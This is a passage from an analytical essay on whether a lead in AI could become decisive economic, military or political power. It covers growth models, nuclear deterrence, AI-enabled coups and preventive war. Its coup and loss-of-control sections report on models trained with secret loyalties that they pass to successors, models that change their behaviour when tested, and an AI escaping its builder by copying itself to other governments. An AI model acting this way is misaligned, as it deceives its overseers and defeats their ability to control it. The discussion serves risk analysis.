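A bloc that outgrows the rest of the world also sets a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first group.

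Davidson doesn't think this would reliably stop them. Some would accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. Others might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

In a bloc of democracies, the ideology would have to hold despite a strong temptation to abandon it. If the richest member produced more than half of the bloc's output, it could repeat the process alone, and no higher government could stop it. Its partners might therefore insist that all members share the technology, which would keep the bloc together but leave no single country dominant.

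### Resources in space

A country could also get ahead by claiming resources that nobody uses yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would control most of the energy in the solar system.

It isn't clear that a country could claim a larger share of the resources in space than its share of the world economy. If the United States produced 60% of world output, it might get only 60% of those resources, especially if others saw the danger and hurried to claim their own. Davidson thinks the first to arrive might be able to take everything, but he leaves the question open.

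A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, even if it claimed only a share proportional to its economic output. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it runs out of things to discover, others catch up and its share falls. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources before then, it keeps its advantage after everyone has the same technology, as long as the claim holds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, so the country would probably have to defend its claim by force.

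### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. A company that automated AI research before its rivals might use the lead to buy up most of the world's compute, lobby for favorable rules or sabotage other developers. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labor, because AI would do far more of it than people would.

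The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its machines, buildings and infrastructure. Davidson estimates the total at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's yearly output. No company could buy half of that, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. He generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month:

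$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

That is more than the $400 trillion the rest of the world has, assuming that total doesn't grow in the meantime. But the result depends almost entirely on the monthly doubling. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion.

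In a Forethought interview about the growth of an automated economy, the guest also estimates that the economy could double roughly once a year if labor were free. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill expect AI to direct human workers at first, then run machines that reproduce without people, and finally build things atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, though natural resources might limit growth.

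In a later note, Davidson said he had become less skeptical. He now thinks the relevant AI is the kind that would exist after a period of rapid self-improvement in software, and that such AI might make physical capital double much faster. He still thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, partly because a government would have strong reasons to stop it from building up so much industrial power.

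A company would have one advantage over a country. It could refuse any sale that helped its rivals, whereas a government would have to stop thousands of separate companies from making such sales. But the starting sum is also large for a company, at more than four times the cash that Anthropic held after its share sale.

### RAND's model of two economies

Davidson's equation has no place for copying or for shortages of chips. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, includes both in a model of a leader and a follower, which could be countries or blocs. It tracks three gaps between them:

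- The technology gap, *x*, is the difference in how productive their technology makes each worker, human or AI.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is the difference in how much AI labor their economies use.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is the difference in their capacity to run AI.

All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 4.6 means that the leader has 100 times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

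d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary head start. Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. The gap shrinks if λ is negative, as the follower copies and invests, and widens if λ is positive. A positive λ₁ means that better technology speeds up further improvements, as in a software feedback loop.

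The remaining terms connect the gaps. Using AI more widely helps the leader learn how to improve it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its chips allow, the shortage holds it back (τ). The income gap, *y*, lets the richer side invest more in hardware (μ). In the simplest case, with plenty of chips and investment that responds quickly, *y* equals *x* + *z*.

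### When the gaps widen

Once the head start has faded, the coefficients determine whether the gaps close. With plenty of chips, they widen if either of these conditions holds:

λ₁ + λ₂ > 0 or βρ > λ₁λ₂

RAND always assumes that λ₂ is negative. If λ₁ is positive, the product λ₁λ₂ is negative too, and the second condition holds for any positive β and ρ. So in this model, self-reinforcing technology is enough to make any lead grow.

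A lead can also grow without it. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other gap didn't affect it. The gaps widen if βρ is greater than the product of λ₁ and λ₂, which is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, because wider use improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

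A shortage of chips slows the leader down, but it may also protect its lead. The main condition for the gaps to widen then becomes:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

The leader uses its higher income to buy hardware, gains more experience from running more AI, and earns still more. With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and β at 0.9, this cycle works if μ is above about 0.036. By RAND's conversion, that means investing an extra 3.6% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure. This is a lot in peacetime, but well below the 10% that Sytsma uses for a wartime-scale mobilization.

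If investment responds slowly to higher productivity, income gaps take longer to appear, but when chips are plentiful, the delay doesn't affect whether they eventually widen.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen ones. The runs cover eight scenarios, which combine head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months with fast or slow investment. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results after 20 years:

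| Head start and investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

In each scenario, about 20% of runs converged. A longer head start hardly changed that share, but it made extreme outcomes more common among the runs that did not converge.

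To reach a 100-fold income gap from equality in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. If it then spent 10% of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire income. In the middle column's runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. A gap can therefore fit RAND's definition of a decisive economic advantage and still be smaller than many gaps between rich countries today.

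Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, technology was self-reinforcing in 1,942 (96%). Investment in hardware was the main cause in 80, and the flywheel alone in two. The flywheel alone is rarely the main cause, partly because a leader that uses more and more AI soon runs short of chips, after which its growth depends on how much hardware it can buy.

According to Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

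### Why these shares are not probabilities

The share of runs with each outcome depends on the ranges that Sytsma chose, and every value within a range was equally likely. The results therefore do not show a 50% chance that the leader ends up 100 times richer. The range for λ₁ was −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of it was positive. Since a positive λ₁ always makes the gaps widen, at least 62.5% of runs could be expected to diverge whatever the values of the other coefficients.

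The top of that range is itself a guess. It starts from an estimate that software progress doubles effective compute every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that AI makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speedup survives copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Estimates of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress give some support to the figure of one half. The figure of one quarter is mostly a simplifying assumption, though it determines how well followers can copy, which is the main point in dispute. If only a tenth of the speedup survived, the maximum would be about 0.2.

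β and ρ are even less certain. Sytsma says that they have no empirical precedent and lets each take any value from 0 to 1. This also favors divergence. Even with λ₁ and λ₂ at their most negative values, about 65% of random pairs of β and ρ would make the gaps widen if chips were plentiful.

Readers can partly correct for this by using their own estimate of the chance that λ₁ is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or 5.5%. If the rest of the model is right, this gives:

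| Chance that technology is self-reinforcing | Chance of a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (implied by RAND's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

The model also keeps its coefficients constant, so a follower doesn't try harder or find more to copy as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the model would predict a very large but finite gap instead of endless divergence. The model leaves out alliances, war and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. It is more useful for showing which feedbacks could make a lead grow than for estimating how likely that is.

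### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do late in the process. In each run that had reached a 100-fold gap, the follower stepped in when the leader's income was five times its own. It tried one of two packages. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, investment and technical progress. "Ecosystem containment" uses measures such as standards and procurement rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each package prevented a 100-fold gap within the original 20 years:

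| Package and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |

When medium denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years with self-reinforcing technology and 4.9 years without it.

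The success rate with self-reinforcing technology is low largely because the policy package has a small effect. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by 0.04, while its positive values range up to 0.50. About 92% of those values would stay positive, and in those cases the lead would keep growing. A policy that lowered λ₁ by 0.3 would do much better, but nobody knows whether one exists.

With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about 25% of 100-fold gaps if it began early, but this share fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength. That seems too general, because without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it was three times as successful as weak denial. The case for acting early is strongest when a government can manage only a mild policy or fears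 that AI is speeding up its own development.

Acting early has a drawback, since a small lead might have disappeared anyway. It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The United States can restrict China's access to chips because it is ahead and has allies that make chipmaking equipment. A country with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader couldn't replace.

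### If people remain necessary

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace people in every task, including physical ones. Total labor is then the number of people plus the number of AI workers times the productivity of each AI worker relative to a person. In the model, an AI worker produces between 1 and 16 times as much as a person. A machine can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which makes it about four times as productive, and it might also be four times as efficient.

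An appendix to the RAND report relaxes this assumption. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI labor can replace human labor. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, and that it matters less once AI does most of the work. That is true if σ is above 1. Suppose there is already ten times as much AI labor as human labor. Under the appendix's formula, 1% more AI labor raises total effective labor by 0.76% if σ is 2, but by only 0.005% if σ is 0.3. In the second case, the economy can't make use of more AI because it has too few people to do the rest of the work.

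Some economists think the low value is closer to the truth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the elasticity between different tasks. They describe tasks as "weak links" because the ones an economy does badly limit its total output, however well it does the rest. If AI took over tasks that account for a third of GDP and did them infinitely well, GDP would rise by less than 20% under their formula. With an elasticity of 0.75, however, it would more than triple.

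Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run, in which machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth rises only from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) suggests that people might, for example, still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

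Most economists expect even less growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, whose median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year in 2050. Their median forecast was only 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%, in a scenario where AI outperforms people at many tasks by 2030, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that can do nearly all industrial work. The economists cited slow adoption, aging populations, and the years it takes to build power plants and factories.

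They gave this scenario a 14% chance. AI progress has sped up since the survey closed in February 2026, so many of them might now give a higher figure. But that wouldn't change their forecast of how such AI would affect growth. If the leader grew at 7% a year and the follower at 2.5%, the leader's income relative to the follower's would rise about 2.4-fold in 20 years, far short of 100-fold.

The economists may be relying too much on the past, since no earlier technology could do every job. If AI and robots can do everything, no weak links remain to hold back growth, and the case for explosive growth becomes much stronger. Much then depends on how long that takes. If a follower stayed five years behind the leader in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, the leader's economy would be about a third larger than the follower's when growth is 6% and about 60% larger when it is 10%. The five-year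 lead would become decisive only near the end of the simulation, after the follower had had three decades to copy, invest or find allies.

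## How a lead in AI could become military or political control

Wealth alone would not let a leader in AI rule a country that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is nearly 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025, first published in Foreign Affairs) attributes this largely to their nuclear arsenals. To dominate such a rival, a leader would need AI that could neutralize those weapons. Seizing power at home would instead require AI that could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse the leader's orders.

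### What it would take to defeat a nuclear power

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways AI might take this ability away. The attacker could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the command systems that would order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles the rival launched in reply.

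If the attacker does not fully succeed, the rival can still bargain. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak government fighting for its survival can be willing to accept more risk than a strong government whose survival is not at stake.

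### Finding every weapon

Missile silos are fixed targets, so nuclear powers also keep weapons on submarines and, in Russia and China, on trucks. AI could help find these mobile weapons, since the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that AI might shrink the area an attacker must search by orders of magnitude.

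But the attacker has to find everything, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the rival has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 105 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

An attacker couldn't know that its odds of success had reached 99.9%, because it can't rehearse the attack. The rival can also lower those odds cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving its launchers faster. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to improve such deception and so help deterrence survive.

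Some strategists think an attacker could gain a lot without destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal. They see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and the US government has long planned to limit the damage from a nuclear war by targeting the other side's weapons. On this view, AI that could destroy 90% of a rival's arsenal would make American threats more believable. Most academics reply that the remaining 10% would still do catastrophic damage. Better AI can't settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much damage a leader would accept.

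### Command systems and missile defense

Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but also the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know how vulnerable these systems are. Attackers wouldn't know either, since testing a cyberattack on the real network could look like the start of a war.

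Cutting a government off from its weapons might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Missile defense has to work within about 30 minutes and cope with decoys that cost far less than interceptors. The United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its weapons without missiles.

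*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors can't keep up. Pimpale expects AI to take over most of the design, testing and paperwork in aerospace manufacturing. By the mid-2030s, this could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leader while its rivals' costs stay the same. The leader could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

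Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only bring it level with the price of the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold drop would be hard to reach. At the two rocket companies he cites, research and administration make up 49 to 69% of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings on parts. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

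### How speed changes the odds

Most of these arguments assume the rival has time to respond. If AI improves faster than governments can adapt, the rival may be briefly vulnerable. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice new satellites and interceptors, but not better software for analyzing data the leader already collects, so they might not know they needed new decoys.

A political leader would still have to trust the software. Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and risk the country's safety on it. Armies also take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it.

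A six-month lead, roughly what American developers have over Chinese ones today, is far too short to build the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes, unless AI has also made factories multiply far faster than in any economy so far. Better analysis and hacking are the more plausible threat to deterrence because they wouldn't need new factories. Outsiders can't judge how far either has progressed.

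Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger if it doesn't. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the leader in AI could have much more power over a country that neither has them nor is protected by an ally's. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects that the first armies that use AI well will win similar contests. He guesses that AI will favor defenders once several armies have it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

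### How a race could start a war

Even if a leader could never disarm its rivals, its progress might frighten them into war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a country that races could be overtaken, trigger a war or lose control of its AI. They see two main ways a race makes war more likely.

As AI speeds up warfare, leaders have less time to decide in a crisis, which may tempt them to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and they treat the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent. AI might decide more rationally than a frightened president, but it could miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it. Several governments have promised to keep a "human in the loop", but the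 Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they haven't agreed on what this means and have no way to enforce it.

The other is uncertainty about who is stronger. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and a cyberattack may have crippled one side without its knowledge. Rendall and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Fearon to explain why such uncertainty is dangerous. Suppose two states dispute a territory and each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war. If fighting would cost each of them 5% of the territory's value, neither will accept less than 55% of it, so no division can satisfy both. If both thought the odds were even, each would accept 45%, and they could easily make a deal.

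Fearon's argument that deterrence would survive is therefore only partly reassuring. He may be right that nobody can find every submarine, but a government that doubts this may still launch early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. During those four years the Soviet Union still tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

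American leaders had moral and political reasons for restraint. Winter-Levy says they didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike and didn't want to start another war.

The American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s gave the United States less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. The country had 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe.

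The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. Three weeks after the Soviet test, a Central Intelligence Agency report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A leader that expects to stay ahead for years has little reason to take a drastic step now.

A lead in AI could give its owner more or less power than the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did. An atomic bomb could only destroy things, and owning one didn't help anyone build the next. AI could find targets, run factories and improve itself, so its owner might gain control without killing millions of people, and with fewer moral scruples to overcome. But the United States failed to dominate a country that had no nuclear weapons, whereas an American leader in AI would face China and Russia, which have hundreds or thousands of them.

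### When a developer finds a strategic secret

A developer's AI can also discover something of military value before any government does. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal version of Claude had found in lattice cryptography. Governments are adopting it because it is meant to resist quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption in use today. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

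The attack is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so making the problem larger adds much less protection than cryptographers had hoped. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, found in its initial assessment that the algorithm doesn't break the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep switching to the new methods. The panel's report dates from November, so its members had probably seen the results before the public did. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

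Anthropic published the attack with proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders could assess the danger within days. That choice was easier because the attack doesn't break the main standards, and using it would take a more powerful quantum computer than anyone is known to have. A developer that found a way to read a rival state's messages today would have much more to lose by publishing, and its government might forbid it to. Britain kept secret until the 1970s that it had broken Germany's Enigma code.

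According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency said that Anthropic's results were separate from unpublished findings about encryption now in use. Those findings had led American officials to urge a faster switch away from that encryption that same week, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A ruler needs other people's help to arrest opponents, watch a population or close a parliament. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law that night, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

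Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each of whom is 95% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

If AI that always obeys replaces 45 of them, only five people can still refuse, and the chance rises to:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

People don't decide independently whether to join a coup. A soldier who sees a comrade refuse may refuse too, though a plot can survive a few refusals. Copies of the same AI model are likely to behave alike, so there might be only one decision among them. If the model was trained to refuse illegal orders, it could stop a coup everywhere, but training it to obey one person could remove every check on that person's power at once.

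Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They describe three mechanisms:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that answers to the leader personally. Davidson says in an interview by Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that officials today can question an order's legality or delay carrying it out, whereas developers could build AI for "complete obedience".
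- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who controls a model's training makes it serve that person while it appears to serve its users. If the model then helps to train its successors, it may pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have far better AI than everyone else and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents' systems or design weapons.

A long lead makes exclusive access more likely. Davidson expects that a developer whose AI is improving itself might keep its best models for internal research, and that a few hundred or a few thousand people could end up controlling them. A lead also makes secret loyalties more dangerous. An army can use one company's AI to check another's when several developers have equally good models, but if one developer is far ahead, the army may run everything on a single model that no other system is capable enough to inspect.

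### Heads of state and company leaders

Wiblin (2025), in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview with Davidson, separates coups that subvert an existing army from those in which a private group builds its own armed force. In a third scenario, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last suits a head of state, while a company's leaders would have to try one of the others:

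| | Head of state | Company leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Already has | Legal command of soldiers and officials | Control over training and the newest models |
| Lacks | The ability to train a frontier model | An army, police and legal authority |
| Most plausible method | Replacing officials with AI that obeys | Hiding a loyalty in models that the army uses |
| Who could stop it | Courts, legislators, remaining officials and the developer | Staff who notice, outside testers and the state |

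A head of state probably needs less help from AI to seize power, since presidents have overthrown constitutions without it. The developer can do little to stop one, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, because the military can turn to other suppliers and can use a model it has already received where the developer can't monitor it.

To take military or political control, a company's leaders would have to wait until armed forces depended on their AI or secretly build weapons of their own. They would also have to deceive their staff, though this gets easier as AI takes over the research and fewer people understand how a new model was trained. If a president and a company's leaders worked together, the president could supply the armed forces and the company could supply the AI.

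Rendall and colleagues argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. They are responding to Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to stay ahead in AI partly to prevent a lasting dictatorship.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. They say armies should buy AI from more than one developer and should not put all of it under one person's control. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent institutions to prevent exclusive access.

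American law may discourage developers from training models to refuse illegal orders, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic treats training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. A developer whose model refused an illegal order could try to argue that its case was different, but it would risk losing that argument in a dispute with its largest government customer.

A model that judges whether an order is legal will sometimes be wrong, perhaps in the middle of a battle. An army that used it would also depend on the developer's reading of the law, which is close to what the Pentagon objected to. Sharing powerful models with more institutions prevents a monopoly but gives thieves more places to steal them from. The best compromise may be to have models refuse only orders that are flagrant abuses, such as firing on a parliament, and report doubtful ones to several people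 who can overrule each other.

Skeptics can also argue that the danger is remote, because armies still consist mostly of people. Fearon notes that putting a new technology to military use takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree, and this would slow down a plotter too. But before robots replaced any soldiers, a president could remove many checks by using AI for surveillance, prosecutions and tax investigations, where officials can currently object.

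### If the builder can't control the system

A lead gives the builder power only if the system does what the builder wants. Rendall and colleagues explain that it might not, because training rewards a model for the right behavior without revealing why the model behaves that way, and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Today's frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behavior in response. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

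If the builder knows it can't trust its system, it has to keep the system away from weapons and important networks. A competitor with weaker but more reliable AI could then be the stronger military power.

A builder that wrongly trusts its system is in a worse position, because its lead in chips, money and access helps the AI pursue its own goals. Rival states don't necessarily benefit either. Rendall and colleagues note that they might for a while, if an AI trying to escape its builder's control sent copies of itself to weaker governments and promised to help them dominate the world. But those governments couldn't control the AI either.

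Nuclear deterrence might not work against a transformative AI system. It works on governments because they want themselves and their cities to survive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that AI systems may not be deterred in the way people are.

The risk of losing control of the AI also makes a coup riskier for the person who attempts it. A plotter who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI no longer has enough loyal people to shut it down if it stops obeying. An AI with a secret loyalty looks much the same from outside as one with an unintended goal, so an audit that can detect one may also detect the other.

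Fearon doubts that anyone can reason usefully about superintelligence, arguing that no policy could protect against something that might be able to do anything. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The limits that Fearon himself places on AI allow a more specific answer. Even a very intelligent system needs electricity, chips and machines, and at first people would have to supply and repair them. People would have the most leverage over the system during that time, and would lose much of that leverage if they let AI run the power plants and factories as well.

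## How weaker actors and the leader itself can prevent domination

A follower that expects the leader to dominate it one day may want to attack while it still has a chance. Both would usually be better off with a deal, but the leader would have to promise to hold back later, when there might be nobody strong enough to enforce the promise.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that it can cause war between two rational states even if each knows the other's strength and intentions exactly.

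Suppose a leader and a follower dispute a prize worth 1. Today each has a 0.5 chance of winning a fight, which would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth the same to both:

0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

If the follower gets 0.4 of the prize and the leader gets 0.6, the follower does as well as it would by fighting and the leader does better. After the leader's breakthrough, the follower's chance of winning falls to 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the follower, so it would have to accept any offer, even nothing. The leader can promise today to leave the follower 0.4, but the follower knows that the leader will gain 0.4 by breaking that promise. Unless the leader can bind itself to leave the follower at least 0.4, the follower gains by attacking now, although the war wastes a fifth of the prize.

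In Fearon's account, the follower attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its new strength against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise.

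Whether the follower attacks also depends on how large its losses from war would be relative to the prize. If they would equal half the prize's value or more, attacking now is worth nothing, so the follower may as well wait. The losses from a nuclear war would exceed the value of almost anything states normally dispute. But if the follower thinks its survival is at stake, the prize is much larger, and the same losses are a smaller share of it.

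If the prize is a yearly income, the leader could try to pay in advance by giving up all of this year's income before its breakthrough. But if one year's income is a tenth of the prize's total value, this raises the value of waiting only from 0 to 0.1, still far below 0.4.

Sharing the AI that makes the leader stronger works better. If sharing keeps the follower's chance of winning at 0.5 after the breakthrough, fighting is still worth 0.4 to the follower, and the leader has no reason to offer less. Fearon points to a precedent in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to give them less reason to attack.

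Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, which a fast software feedback loop might produce. But such a shift may never happen if everyone can see it coming. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed that a follower able to fully observe a military build-up can deter the leader from starting one by threatening to attack in time to stop it, so war requires some uncertainty about what the leader is doing. AI development leaves plenty of room for such uncertainty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images can help estimate a data center's capacity but can't show which algorithms it runs.

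### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states restrain each other with threats of sabotage. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would happen before the leader could use its system.

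The rivals first have to detect the project, so they would watch chips, data centers and the activities of leading scientists for signs that a state was close to a red line. The main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without people.

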